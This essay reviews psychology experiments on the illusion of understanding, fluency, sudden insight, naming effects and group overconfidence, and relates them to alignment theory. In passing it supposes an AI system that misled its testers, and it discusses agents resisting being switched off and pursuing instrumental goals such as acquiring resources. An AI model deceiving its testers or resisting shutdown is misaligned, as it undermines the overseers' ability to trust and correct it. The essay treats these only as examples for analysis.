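To study the same question, Wilson and Marsh had participants explain six devices one at a time and rate each immediately after explaining it, as in the 2002 procedure. Participants then rated again the six devices they had not explained. Both sets of ratings fell, and the ratings of the unexplained devices fell further. Wilson and Marsh suggest that people may be overgeneralising from their failures. There may be a simpler reason for the difference in size. People rated the unexplained devices after struggling through six explanations, but rated the first explained device after only one. If each failure lowers people's confidence a little more, the ratings they made last would fall the furthest.

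Wilson and Marsh also found that the quality of people's explanations affected how far they lowered their ratings of the devices they had explained, but not of the others. In their earlier work, people whose explanations contained fewer causal links lowered their ratings more. If the drop were only a general loss of confidence, the quality of an explanation should not matter more for the device it was about, so people do seem to notice specific gaps.

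*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis supervised by two of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments, combines these findings. According to its model, failing to explain something makes people temporarily recognise the gaps in their knowledge of it, and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The first effect is the usual account. The model adds the second, and the standard before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two.

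The thesis reports six preregistered experiments and an analysis in which ChatGPT scored the quality of the explanations. People lowered their ratings of their understanding more when their first rating exceeded the quality of their explanation by more. This held only for the things they explained, as the model predicts. But part of this correlation may be an artifact, because the first rating is used to calculate both the drop and the gap. If someone who would normally choose 4 happens to choose 5, both become one point larger without any change in the person's understanding. Wilson and Marsh's count of causal links is better evidence because it does not depend on the first rating.

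The thesis also complicates the contrast between devices and other knowledge. People showed no illusion about common procedures, as in 2002, but they did show one about the plots of familiar films. When common procedures were added to the items people rated in the design of the earlier experiments, the drop disappeared. Neither of the model's two effects clearly predicts this. Perhaps people who can explain a procedure never experience the failure that triggers both effects, or perhaps a few easy items keep people's confidence about the rest steady. Either way, the size of the illusion seems to depend on what else people are rating.

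### Whether the correction lasts

Meyers and colleagues did not measure how long people's ratings stay lower, but thought the effect was more likely to fade quickly than to last. Wilson tested this in the same manuscript as the experiment with twelve devices, by putting people through the procedure twice, a week apart. Some of the correction remained after a week, both for devices people had explained in the first session and for devices that were new to them.

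The new devices are informative because people could not have discovered gaps in their knowledge of those devices the week before. They had either become more modest in general or learned to expect to be asked for an explanation. The second would make them more careful in the laboratory but might not affect how they judge themselves elsewhere.

Wilson also found that when people repeated the procedure, they lowered their ratings again, and by more than the first time. If the first session had taught them how little they understood, the second drop should have been smaller. Failing to explain something once does not seem to stop people from overrating their understanding later.

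She also considers whether the whole effect could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by ones nearer the average. Regression pulls high ratings down and low ratings up, so it leaves the group's average about the same. It may help explain why the most confident people's ratings fall the most, but not why the group's average falls. A better candidate is the tendency to give higher answers the first time a question is asked, which the control groups in the Meyers experiments measure.

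### How far the results reach

Most of the participants in these experiments were undergraduates, children or people who take online surveys for pay. Fisher and Keil come closest to studying experts, but they studied people's college subjects rather than their current research. Keil remarked in *Folkscience* (2003) that most scientists do know the deep causal patterns in their own narrow areas, but in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) he noted recent views that scientists "may not be so different" from lay people, whose understanding is coarse and full of gaps. He backed neither remark with a measurement of how well scientists judge their own explanations.

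It is also unclear what would count as an illusion in a scientist. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every scientific explanation is incomplete, because the world has more causes than anyone can list. A researcher who gives an incomplete explanation makes the mistake that Rozenblit and Keil studied only if they believe the explanation is more complete than it is.

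The topics differ from those in alignment theory even more than the participants differ from alignment researchers. Engineers know exactly how a zipper works, so an experimenter can ask a question that has a right answer and give participants an expert's explanation. Nobody can write such an explanation of what makes a system an agent. Someone explaining a zipper is also likely to get stuck at an obvious point, when they have to say what pushes the teeth together. Someone explaining agency can keep introducing abstract terms, such as goals, preferences and plans, and may never get stuck.

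The ratings measure how well people think they understand something, and a lower rating can be as wrong as a higher one. Researchers can tell whether people have become more accurate only by comparing the ratings with the quality of the explanations, which few of these experiments do. Even Wilson and Marsh's count of causal links is a partial measure, since they counted any link in which one part acts on another, without requiring it to be correct. The participants who felt surer about speedometers and snow after explaining them may have remembered more than they expected, or they may have written something false that satisfied them, and their ratings would have gone up either way.

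## Experiments on easy reading, equations and sudden insight

Someone who writes a false explanation of a speedometer and comes away more confident than before may have found it easy to write. Psychologists use the word fluency for how easily people read, recall or otherwise process something. Fluency is some evidence that people know a subject well, because they recall and follow familiar subjects more easily. But a sentence can also be easy to read because it is short, clearly printed or already familiar. People who overlook these causes may take the ease as a sign that the sentence is true, or that they have learned something from it.

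### Ease mistaken for truth and for learning

People tend to believe a statement more when repetition has made it easier to process. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) call this "truth effect" robust and cite studies that found it for advertisements, political opinions, rumours, health claims and stereotypes. They add that people underestimate how much repetition affects their judgments. In a thesis at Kingston University, Henderson varied the gap between repetitions from nothing to a month and found, contrary to earlier claims, that the effect shrank as the gap grew. If this carries over to research groups, colleagues who repeat a claim every day will believe it more than someone who met it once last month, even if nobody has given a new reason for it.

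Students can make a similar mistake about their own learning. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared how much students in large introductory physics courses at Harvard felt they had learned with how they did on a test. Students were randomly assigned to two rooms. For a class on static equilibrium, one room had a lecture and the other had active learning, and for the next class, on fluids, the rooms swapped. Both rooms got the same content and handouts, and the lecturers were experienced and highly rated. The lecturer told students how to solve each problem, while students in the active class tried it in small groups before the instructor gave the solution.

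The students then took a 12-question test and rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". Those in the active classes scored higher but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, almost 150 undergraduates took part, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment the next semester. Deslauriers's explanation is that students who hear a superb lecturer feel they are learning but will not remember the material an hour later. The lecture is easy to follow because the lecturer understands the physics, and the students take that ease as a sign that they understand it too.

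The experiment compared two ways of teaching, so it does not show that, within one class, the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least. The result also depends on the students and the setting. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students, who covered high blood pressure one day and heart tracings the next. The test writers had not seen the lessons, and the instructors had not seen the tests. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the interactive sessions than after lectures. They also felt that they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations, the opposite of what the Harvard students felt. These students had already done team-based learning in their first year, so the interactive format may have seemed less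 of a strain.

As a group, the medical students preferred the format that taught them more, but nearly all the gain on the test came from students whose first-year grades were in the lower half. Students in the upper half gained 0.05 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, yet they rated their learning 0.48 higher. They seem to have been responding to something other than how much they had learned, perhaps how much they enjoyed the session, which the survey also asked about.

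A survey of ordinary courses fits the Harvard result better. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. The students were not randomly assigned to classes, so other differences between the courses may explain the gap.

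### Hard-to-read type does not help

If ease makes people overconfident, a little difficulty might make them more careful. In 2007 Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues reported an experiment that seemed to show this. They gave 40 Princeton students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the problems in normal type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small grey type that was hard to read.

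The explanation was that an answer feels less right when the reading has been hard work, so people check it. *Mindless Math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2019) cites research that supports part of this, in which people's sense that an answer was right predicted how much longer they thought about it. That result would also be expected if clarity is a signal to stop inquiring, as Nguyen supposes.

Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read type made people slightly slower but had no effect on how many problems they solved. They also looked for conditions under which the type might help, such as particular levels of ability or ways of presenting the problems, and found none. The original result, from 40 people, was probably a fluke.

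The failure helps explain why some difficulty is useful. The students in the active classes had to think harder about physics, whereas people reading grey letters only have to work harder to make out the text. In TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, Deslauriers and his colleague Logan McCarty advise teachers to tell students that cognitive struggle is a sign of deep learning. This is reasonable advice for students struggling with the problem itself, but a theorist who has struggled through an obscure essay on agency may have learned only how its author writes.

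### A meaningless equation

People can be impressed by a text because they cannot follow it. Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science, thought that people there often used mathematics to make papers look more impressive. His paper *The nonsense math effect* (2012) tested how readers respond to this. He recruited 200 American adults online, all with postgraduate degrees (88% master's, the rest PhDs), and asked them to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food-sharing among people who fish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

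Each participant rated both abstracts, one of which, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end. Eriksson had adapted this sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. It presented a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave an equation. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. He subtracted each person's rating of the abstract without the equation from their rating of the one with it.

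| Field of the rater's degree | Number of raters | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant for the humanities and social science group and for the "other" group, but not for the medical group or the mathematics, science and technology group. Experience of reading research did not help, since people who had read over 100 reports showed at least as strong an effect as those who had read 10 to 100. The medical group was too small to support any conclusion. Given the spread of ratings in the mathematics, science and technology group, the true effect there could be anywhere from a penalty of about six points to an advantage of about three, so a small bias remains possible.

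The equation in Eriksson's experiment made the abstract harder to understand, so his result does not fit the idea that people simply prefer what is easy. He mentions the anthropologist Dan Sperber's "guru effect", in which people are impressed by what they do not understand. How people interpret their own difficulty probably depends on what they expect. They expect to follow a lecture, so they take ease as a sign that they are learning, but they expect a research abstract to contain things beyond them, so they can take obscurity as a sign of depth.

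This is mildly reassuring for alignment theory, since people with mathematical training are the most likely to read its formal work. But Eriksson cautioned that he had not tested mathematical training itself, and that the groups may have differed in some other way. He did point to a similar result from Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. This made the explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists, so expertise in the relevant subject does seem to protect people from irrelevant material.

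Formal work on alignment poses a different problem, because the mathematics is usually relevant and often correct. A paper may prove a theorem about a formal object it calls an agent, and a trained reader can check the proof without learning whether the object resembles what anyone meant by "agent". Eriksson had seen researchers "uncritically take properties of a mathematical model to be properties of the real world", but his equation could not prompt this mistake, because nobody with mathematical training could have taken it for a model of turtle hunting. An experiment closer to alignment theory would give mathematicians a sound theorem with a poorly chosen interpretation and see whether they noticed.

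Mathematical training might even make that mistake more likely. A reader who has worked through a hard proof may, as Ylikoski suggested, mistake understanding the proof for understanding the subject. People who write such definitions can also become attached to the elegant ones. Eriksson's data concern a cruder trick and provide no evidence for either possibility.

### Sudden insight makes claims seem truer

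Fluency is usually a mild feeling that people may not notice. Insight is much more noticeable, because it brings a sudden "aha" feeling that a solution has arrived, usually with pleasure and confidence. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether people might transfer this confidence from a puzzle to a claim. They gave 300 people 26 statements, half of them true, in which one word was an anagram. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a “dark side”*, gives the example "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea", which is false because the islands belong to Australia. Participants had 20 seconds to unscramble the word before they saw the answer. They then reported whether they had felt an "aha" and rated how true the statement was.

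People solved about 60% of the anagrams and reported an "aha" on 39% of trials. They rated both true and false statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still when the solution had come with an "aha". The "aha" came from unscrambling a word, and working out that "idnionsea" is "Indonesia" gives no evidence about who governs the Cocos Islands. But the word was part of the claim, so the insight was not completely unrelated to it.

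The researchers could not control who had an "aha" on which statement, so another explanation is possible. Someone who already believed that the islands were Indonesian might have found the word more quickly and rated the statement as truer, even if the "aha" had no influence.

A later study partly rules this out. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, used 15 claims that nobody can prove or refute, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They recruited 3,000 people in two samples, the second to check the results of the first. One group had to unscramble the last word ("oinliusl"), while a control group read the complete sentence. Both groups rated how true the claims were on a scale from 1 to 12. In the first sample, the anagram group's average rating was 6.62 and the control group's was 5.75. In the second, the averages were 6.81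 and 6.22. When people solved an anagram, their ratings averaged about 7.3 if they had an "aha", compared with 6.3 and 6.5 in the two samples if they did not.

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that fluency cannot explain these results. A complete sentence is easier to read than one with a scrambled word, so fluency would have raised the control group's ratings. However, the researchers excluded people who solved no anagrams or had no "aha" moments, which left 443 people with anagrams and 807 without in the first sample. This weakens the comparison, because the remaining people in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

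To deal with this, the researchers ran a second experiment with hints, so that all groups had similar tasks. People who solved the anagram as part of the claim gave an average rating of 6.94. People who solved the anagram first, then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim, gave 5.98, although they had nearly as many "aha" moments. This was about the same as the 5.97 and 5.90 from people who solved anagrams only after rating a claim. The researchers concluded that the insight has to coincide with the claim to affect belief. But people in the delay group also solved the anagram on its own, without the unfinished sentence, so we can't tell whether their ratings were lower because of the wait or because the insight no longer completed the claim.

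An increase of about one point on a 12-point scale is small, and nobody measured whether it lasted. Still, it is notable that a word puzzle affected people's views on free will at all. A theorist's insight is about the idea itself, so there is no separate puzzle to trace the feeling to. Laukkonen and colleagues wonder how much stronger the effect of a relevant insight might be. They also cite studies in which people better remembered ideas that came with an "aha", and others suggesting that insight makes it harder for people to change their minds.

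### Insights into puzzles are usually right

Some good evidence supports trusting one's insights. In Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, Carola Salvi pointed out that the history of discovery is full of successful insights, perhaps because people do not report the failures. So Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) counted both successes and failures in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*. In four experiments, they gave people short puzzles and asked whether each answer had come suddenly or through step-by-step analysis. The puzzles included anagrams, picture-and-word riddles, incomplete line drawings and remote associates, in which one has to find a word that goes with three others, such as "bag" for "sleeping", "bean" and "trash".

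In all four experiments, answers that people reached by insight were right more often than answers they reached by analysis. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* reports 93.7% for insight and 78.3% for analysis, with 15 seconds for each puzzle. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight enters awareness all at once, when unconscious work on the problem is complete, whereas someone who is still analysing when the time runs out can offer a guess. Consistent with this, failures were more often wrong answers when people relied on analysis, and more often missing answers when they relied on insight.

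A later study with more than 400 people found the same advantage on three kinds of word puzzle, but with much lower rates of success. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* gives these shares of right answers, among the answers that people submitted:

| Type of puzzle | Reached by insight | Reached by analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Remote associates | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
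| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

On the TriBond puzzles, answers that came by insight were twice as likely to be right as answers that came by analysis, but most insight answers were still wrong. Similarly, in the invented example of 1,000 ideas, a click raised an idea's chances by a factor of two and a half, but only to 25%.

The comparison is also biased in favour of insight. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, point out that everyone starts a puzzle by thinking about it, and only successful attempts are likely to end in an insight. People who have no insight either give no answer, which Salvi and colleagues did not count, or guess, which counts against analysis. Suppose Anna answers only when a solution springs to mind. Out of 100 puzzles she answers 50 and gets 47 right, which is 94%. Ben writes down his best guess whenever time is running out. He answers 80 and gets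 60 right, which is 75%. Ben has solved more puzzles than Anna, and if he had submitted only the 50 answers he was surest of, he might have scored 94% too. Anna's insights are no less reliable for this, but the figures for analysis include many answers that people did not trust when they gave them.

Insight does worse on some puzzles. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau report that one group found large effects in most of the studies it collected on insight's advantage, but could not reproduce that advantage on its own visual and spatial puzzles. More than 20% of insights were wrong on magic tricks and line drawings, where several answers may seem plausible.

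Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau used riddles called stumpers to separate being right from feeling sure. In one, a truck with its headlights off approaches a brown cow on a country road. There are no streetlights on and no moon, yet the driver easily sees the cow. The answer is that it is daytime. People can think of ingenious wrong answers to such riddles and be quite happy with them. In the first study, 148 people tried 25 stumpers and rated their certainty and their "aha" feeling from 1 to 100 before they learned the answer. The average "aha" rating was 45.8 for right answers and 28.0 for wrong ones, so the feeling gave some indication of whether an answer was right.

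But most of that information came from certainty. When the researchers analysed certainty and correctness together, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty went with an increase of 0.59 standard deviations in the "aha" rating, while being right added only 0.09. In the second study, with 147 people, the figures were 0.64 and 0.09. People who felt sure of a wrong answer also reported a strong "aha". So the feeling is informative only as far as people can tell whether they are right, which they nearly always can with an anagram but only sometimes with a riddle.

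### Why open questions are different

These findings are compatible, because in most of the puzzles people could recognise the right answer as soon as they had it. They could quickly check whether "bag" went with all three words, and they knew in advance that the answer would be a common English word, which ruled out nearly everything else. A theorist who asks what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal has no similarly limited set of candidates and no quick test. The answer could be a definition, a theorem or the discovery that the question was badly posed, and a definition that seems to work for three examples may fail for the fourth.

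Laukkonen and colleagues theorize that an "aha" feeling serves as a signal that a new idea agrees with what a person already knows, including knowledge they could not easily put into words. If so, the feeling is only as reliable as that knowledge. English speakers know English words well, so their insights about anagrams are mostly right. But people take up deconfusion because they suspect that their existing concepts are muddled, and an idea that agrees with muddled concepts may feel just as good. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the mathematician John Nash, who suffered from delusions. Asked why he had believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world, he answered that these ideas had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones. Nash could test his mathematical ideas by trying to prove them.

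Experimenters can also induce false insights. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Hilary Grimmer and colleagues first got people thinking about a set of related words, then showed them anagrams that looked like another word from the same set but had a different solution. People often had an "aha" for the wrong word, and this required both the earlier theme and the visual resemblance. A researcher who has spent months with one framework may be similarly primed when a new system behaves in a way that resembles one of the framework's concepts, although nobody has run that experiment. False insights felt weaker than true ones on average, so the strength of the feeling is some evidence that an insight is true, but a person with only one insight to judge has little to compare it with.

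People can feel an "aha" without having solved anything. In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026) had 64 students solve word puzzles and also list members of categories, such as fruits or things that are green. The students reported about equally strong "aha" moments in both tasks, even though listing green things involves little discovery. The sample was too small to rule out a small difference. As the students ran out of obvious answers, the ones they still found were increasingly likely to come with an "aha". Someone brainstorming definitions of agency may therefore get this feeling just because an unusual idea came to them after a long pause.

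Careful thinkers seem to have false insights too. The main result of another paper by Grimmer's group is its title, *Thinking style and psychosis proneness do not predict false insights* (2022). *The Illusion of Insight* (2023), also by Grimmer and colleagues, found that detailed warnings made false "aha" moments less common but did not prevent them.

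## Experiments and surveys on labels, specialist vocabulary and agreement within a group

Most participants in the experiments on explaining, reading and insight worked alone when judging their own understanding, but theorists usually work in groups. When a theorist has an insight, it gets a name, colleagues start using the name, and the group discusses the idea. These steps can make people more confident in the idea without giving them a new reason to believe it.

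### Naming a tendency

In Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep, and they applaud. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether ordinary people also find this kind of explanation satisfying.

Giffin and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 160 American adults recruited online. Each participant read one short story about someone's odd behaviour. In one story, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting home from his office because a colleague jokingly told him to. Some participants read that Randy did this because he has a tendency to imitate other people and obey their commands. Others read that he has "Depathapy", followed by the same description of the tendency. The researchers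 had made the word up, so it gave no information about Randy. Participants then rated how satisfying the explanation was from 1 to 7. The later experiments changed the wording that both groups read.

| Experiment | What both groups read about Randy | Rating with the name | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He has a tendency to imitate and obey | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| 2 | He has a condition defined by this tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
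| 3 | He has a condition that causes this tendency | 4.08 | 3.74 |

The name made the explanation significantly more satisfying in the first two experiments but not in the third. Giffin and colleagues concluded that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause, so it adds little once the explanation explicitly mentions a cause. Answers to other questions in the first experiment are consistent with this. People who read the name thought it more likely that everyone with Depathapy shares a single cause (4.21 against 3.73) and that another person with it would act as Randy did (5.31 against 4.29). They also blamed Randy less. They were not reliably more likely to think that experts recognised the disorder, which counts against the idea that the name worked by suggesting medical authority.

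The evidence from the third experiment is weaker than it looks, because the printed averages do not fit the reported tests. In the tests, adding the word "causes" raised satisfaction with the unnamed explanation by 0.41 standard deviations, but the averages rose only from 3.58 to 3.74, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. One or the other must contain an error. The basic result, that a made-up name makes an explanation more satisfying, does not depend on these figures. Later researchers repeated it and found that the effect lasted when people judged from memory a week later.

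Inferring a cause from a name is sometimes reasonable. Disease names often mark a shared cause, and Giffin and colleagues note that the medieval scholars whom Molière mocked used terms like "dormitive virtue" for real powers inside a thing. They were right about opium, from which the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine early in the nineteenth century. The term usefully placed the cause in the opium rather than in the patient, but the examiners were wrong to applaud as though the candidate had identified it.

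Nouns seem to have a similar effect. Giffin and colleagues describe an experiment in which children were told that a girl was "a carrot eater" or that she "eats carrots whenever she can". Children who heard the noun were more likely to think that she would still eat carrots later, even if her parents did not encourage her. If adults think about AI systems in this way, they will expect further deception more from a system described as "a schemer" than from one that "misled its testers on Tuesday", even if both descriptions are based on the same test.

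Giffin and colleagues tested only explanations of human behaviour, and they doubt that names would help as much when people do not look for a hidden cause, as with mathematical concepts. So "logical induction" is probably a safer name than "agent" or "goal", because those words come from everyday explanations of why people act, where listeners expect a hidden cause.

### Borrowing understanding from other people

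"Depathapy" was new to everyone in these experiments, whereas members of a research community already use its terms. Hemmatian and Sloman examined the effect of such common use in *Explaining without Information*. They call a label "entrenched" if people in one's community commonly use it. In their first two experiments, people rated explanations as less comprehensive and less natural when the label was not entrenched, regardless of what it implied about causes or features, and even when it was merely another name for the thing to be explained. Two further experiments reproduced the effect.

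The label "Depathapy" succeeded even though nobody uses it, probably because participants who read that Randy "has Depathapy" assumed that somebody did. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a name makes an explanation more satisfying, but less so if people know that nobody around them uses it. A term would then seem to explain more as it spreads through a group, even though its content stays the same.

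Even without a label, people feel that they understand an invented phenomenon better if they are told that scientists understand it, but the effect that Sloman and Rabb (2016) reported in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* is small. According to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), the phenomena included a glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, and the descriptions contained no explanation. In the first experiment, with 69 people, those who read that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding at 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.79 for those who read that scientists did not understand it.

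Sloman and Rabb then tested other explanations for the difference in ratings. Participants might feel some pressure to claim that they understand what others do, or they might be rating how understandable the phenomenon was rather than how well they understood it. In an experiment with 244 people, Sloman and Rabb described some phenomena as easy to understand and others as hard. This should have changed the effect if either explanation were right, but it did not. In the last experiment, with 257 people, they shortened the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation. The average ratings were still 2.10 and 1.90.

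These ratings are all near the bottom of the scale. No participant came away believing that they understood helium rain, and a difference of 0.2 points is unlikely to mislead a theorist by itself. The experiments matter more because the effect appeared even when participants had as little information as possible. It may be larger for newcomers to a research group, who have met the people whose understanding they are borrowing, but that is a guess. The effect is not limited to Americans, since Fullerton, Sloman and Chan predicted and found it in China in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

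People felt they understood a phenomenon better after reading that scientists understood it, but secrecy weakened the effect. In an experiment with 106 people, those who read that scientists understood the phenomenon and could share the explanation rated their own understanding at 1.93 on average. The average was 1.77 for those who read that scientists understood it but that the explanation was a government secret, and 1.63 for those who read that scientists did not understand it. Sloman and Rabb conclude that people borrow understanding only when they could in principle get the explanation. If so, MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most of its research private should have made outsiders less likely to feel that they understood its subject. Public essays present the opposite risk, because knowing that one could look up the argument may feel a little like having done so.

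### Confidence after discussion

Discussion can make people more confident without making them more accurate, depending on what they discuss and with whom. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies in which people discussed a decision and then made it alone. Some predicted the results of sports events, and others decided how much risk a person in an invented dilemma should take. Discussion made people more confident in both tasks, but it did not make the sports predictions more accurate or help people tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. Even when all their partners disagreed with them, people often kept their choice and were no less sure of it.

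Heath and Gonzalez concluded that people in a discussion are mainly building a rationale for what they already think, not collecting information. In their third study, they asked people to build a case for their position alone, and confidence rose in the same way.

This looks like the reverse of the experiments on zippers and speedometers, in which people became less confident after trying to explain something. But the tasks were different. People explaining a zipper get stuck at a missing step, whereas people arguing that one team will beat another only need to find some reasons in favour, and there are nearly always some. A theorist writing an essay on why advanced AI systems will have goals may be doing either. A theorist who tries to work out how training would produce a goal may get stuck and notice it, while one who collects considerations in favour will probably finish more confident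 than before.

Other experiments found that discussion does improve accuracy. Minson and colleagues (2011) had pairs estimate quantities in four studies. Pairs became more accurate when they had to agree on a joint estimate, and they gained more from discussing it than from just exchanging numbers. They also gained more, and yielded to each other more, when they asked about each other's reasons than when they explained their own. The exception was long-term dance partners estimating the scores they would get for their performances. Both partners tended to estimate too high, and discussion did not help. They resembled the like-minded colleagues in the calculation about ideas that click, whose approval was very weak evidence.

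Asher Koriat's work suggests why discussion should help in one case and do harm in another. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) took people who had answered two-choice questions alone, paired them without any discussion, and used the more confident member's answer to each question. This rule did better than the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, and worse than the worse member on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat's explanation is that people's confidence in an answer tracks how widely others share it, not how accurate it is. When pairs discussed the questions in a follow-up, the pattern became stronger in both directions. Without an answer key, the members of a confident majority cannot tell which kind of question they are discussing.

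Working closely with one person can also make people less willing to listen to others. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), pairs and individuals made estimates, then could revise them after seeing someone else's. The pairs were more confident and gave the outside estimate less weight, although they were no better at judging whose estimate was more accurate. If they had given it as much weight as individuals did, their revised estimates would have been significantly better. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* adds that the difference in accuracy between pairs and individuals disappeared after revision, and that groups of four did no better than groups of two or three. It still advises against giving up on teamwork, but recommends warning teams about the overconfidence that comes with it.

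The evidence is mixed on whether people should form their own views before they meet. Allwood, Granhag and Strömwall, in *Effects of dyadic work organization on realism in confidence judgments*, describe two earlier experiments in which people who answered questions alone first were then less overconfident as a pair. In their own experiment, 120 students worked in pairs on 80 general-knowledge questions. Some pairs did everything together, some chose an answer together but rated their confidence separately before agreeing on a rating, and some did both steps separately first. Neither kind of separate work improved the pairs' final confidence ratings. Students who chose an answer together and then rated their confidence separately became more overconfident. Allwood and colleagues suggest that explaining a belief to a partner may have raised confidence, as Heath and Gonzalez found.

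They also mention that pairs judged their own accuracy badly when both members regarded one of them as the expert, or when the discussion consisted only of one member giving an argument for the answer they had chosen. A research group with a respected founder and a shared framework could easily meet both conditions.

### McDermott's complaint about names

AI researchers have worried about their own vocabulary for half a century. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". He thought researchers were right to be proud of exploring weird ideas but had to be more disciplined about it. One habit he criticised was naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hoped they would have, which he called "wishful mnemonics".

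The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's central passage, which the researcher Melanie Mitchell revived in her essay *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. His other example of a dangerous name was "GOAL", one of the words that people who work on deconfusion most want to clarify.

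The substitution also works on theories. Suppose a theorist defines an agent as a system that always picks the available action with the highest expected score, then claims that an agent will resist being switched off. Replacing "agent" with "G0034" makes it easier to see that the claim doesn't follow from the definition. Whether a G0034 resists depends on whether it can affect the switch and whether its score would be lower after it is switched off. Readers easily supply the missing step when they see the word "agent", because the agents they know best are animals and other people, who mostly do not want to die.

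The missing step may still be true. Some theorists argue that most scoring rules would give a system a reason to stay switched on, because it can do little to improve its score once it is off. The original wording is harmful because it hides the need for such an argument, which people could examine and object to.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized a related practice, which they called suggestive definition. An author coins a technical term that already has an attractive everyday meaning, and readers accept that meaning without any argument for it. Their examples include techniques named after "curiosity" and "fear", and "reading comprehension" as the name of a task that a system may perform without comprehending much. They still saw a place for such language, since a properly qualified comparison with the human mind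 can be a source of ideas. But they pointed out that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors must either keep using it or replace it, and will confuse readers either way.

McDermott's complaint needed repeating after forty years, which suggests that it had not changed many habits. Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself. McDermott also ended his paper by expressing faith that people in other fields had equally bad faults. A program full of names like G0034 would be nearly impossible to read, so the advice is best taken as an occasional test rather than a rule for naming everything.

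### Surveys of alignment's vocabulary

Many AI researchers have never encountered the vocabulary of alignment theory, a problem that McDermott's examples did not have. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why experts give such different estimates of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists some of these estimates, from a confident 0% for Yann LeCun through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky.

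Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Most (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The experts who knew the least about such concepts were also the least worried. Field also found that experts fell into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

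Field thinks the gap in knowledge influences how experts judge the risk, and *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise interprets the survey as showing that this gap causes part of the disagreement. A survey taken at one time cannot establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Suppose 30 of 100 experts are worried before they have read anything. Half of these 30 then learn the vocabulary, as do a tenth of the other 70. Of the 22 experts who now know the terms, 15 (68%) are worried, compared with 15 (19%) of the 78 who do not. Knowing the terms is strongly associated with worry in this example, although nobody has changed their mind.

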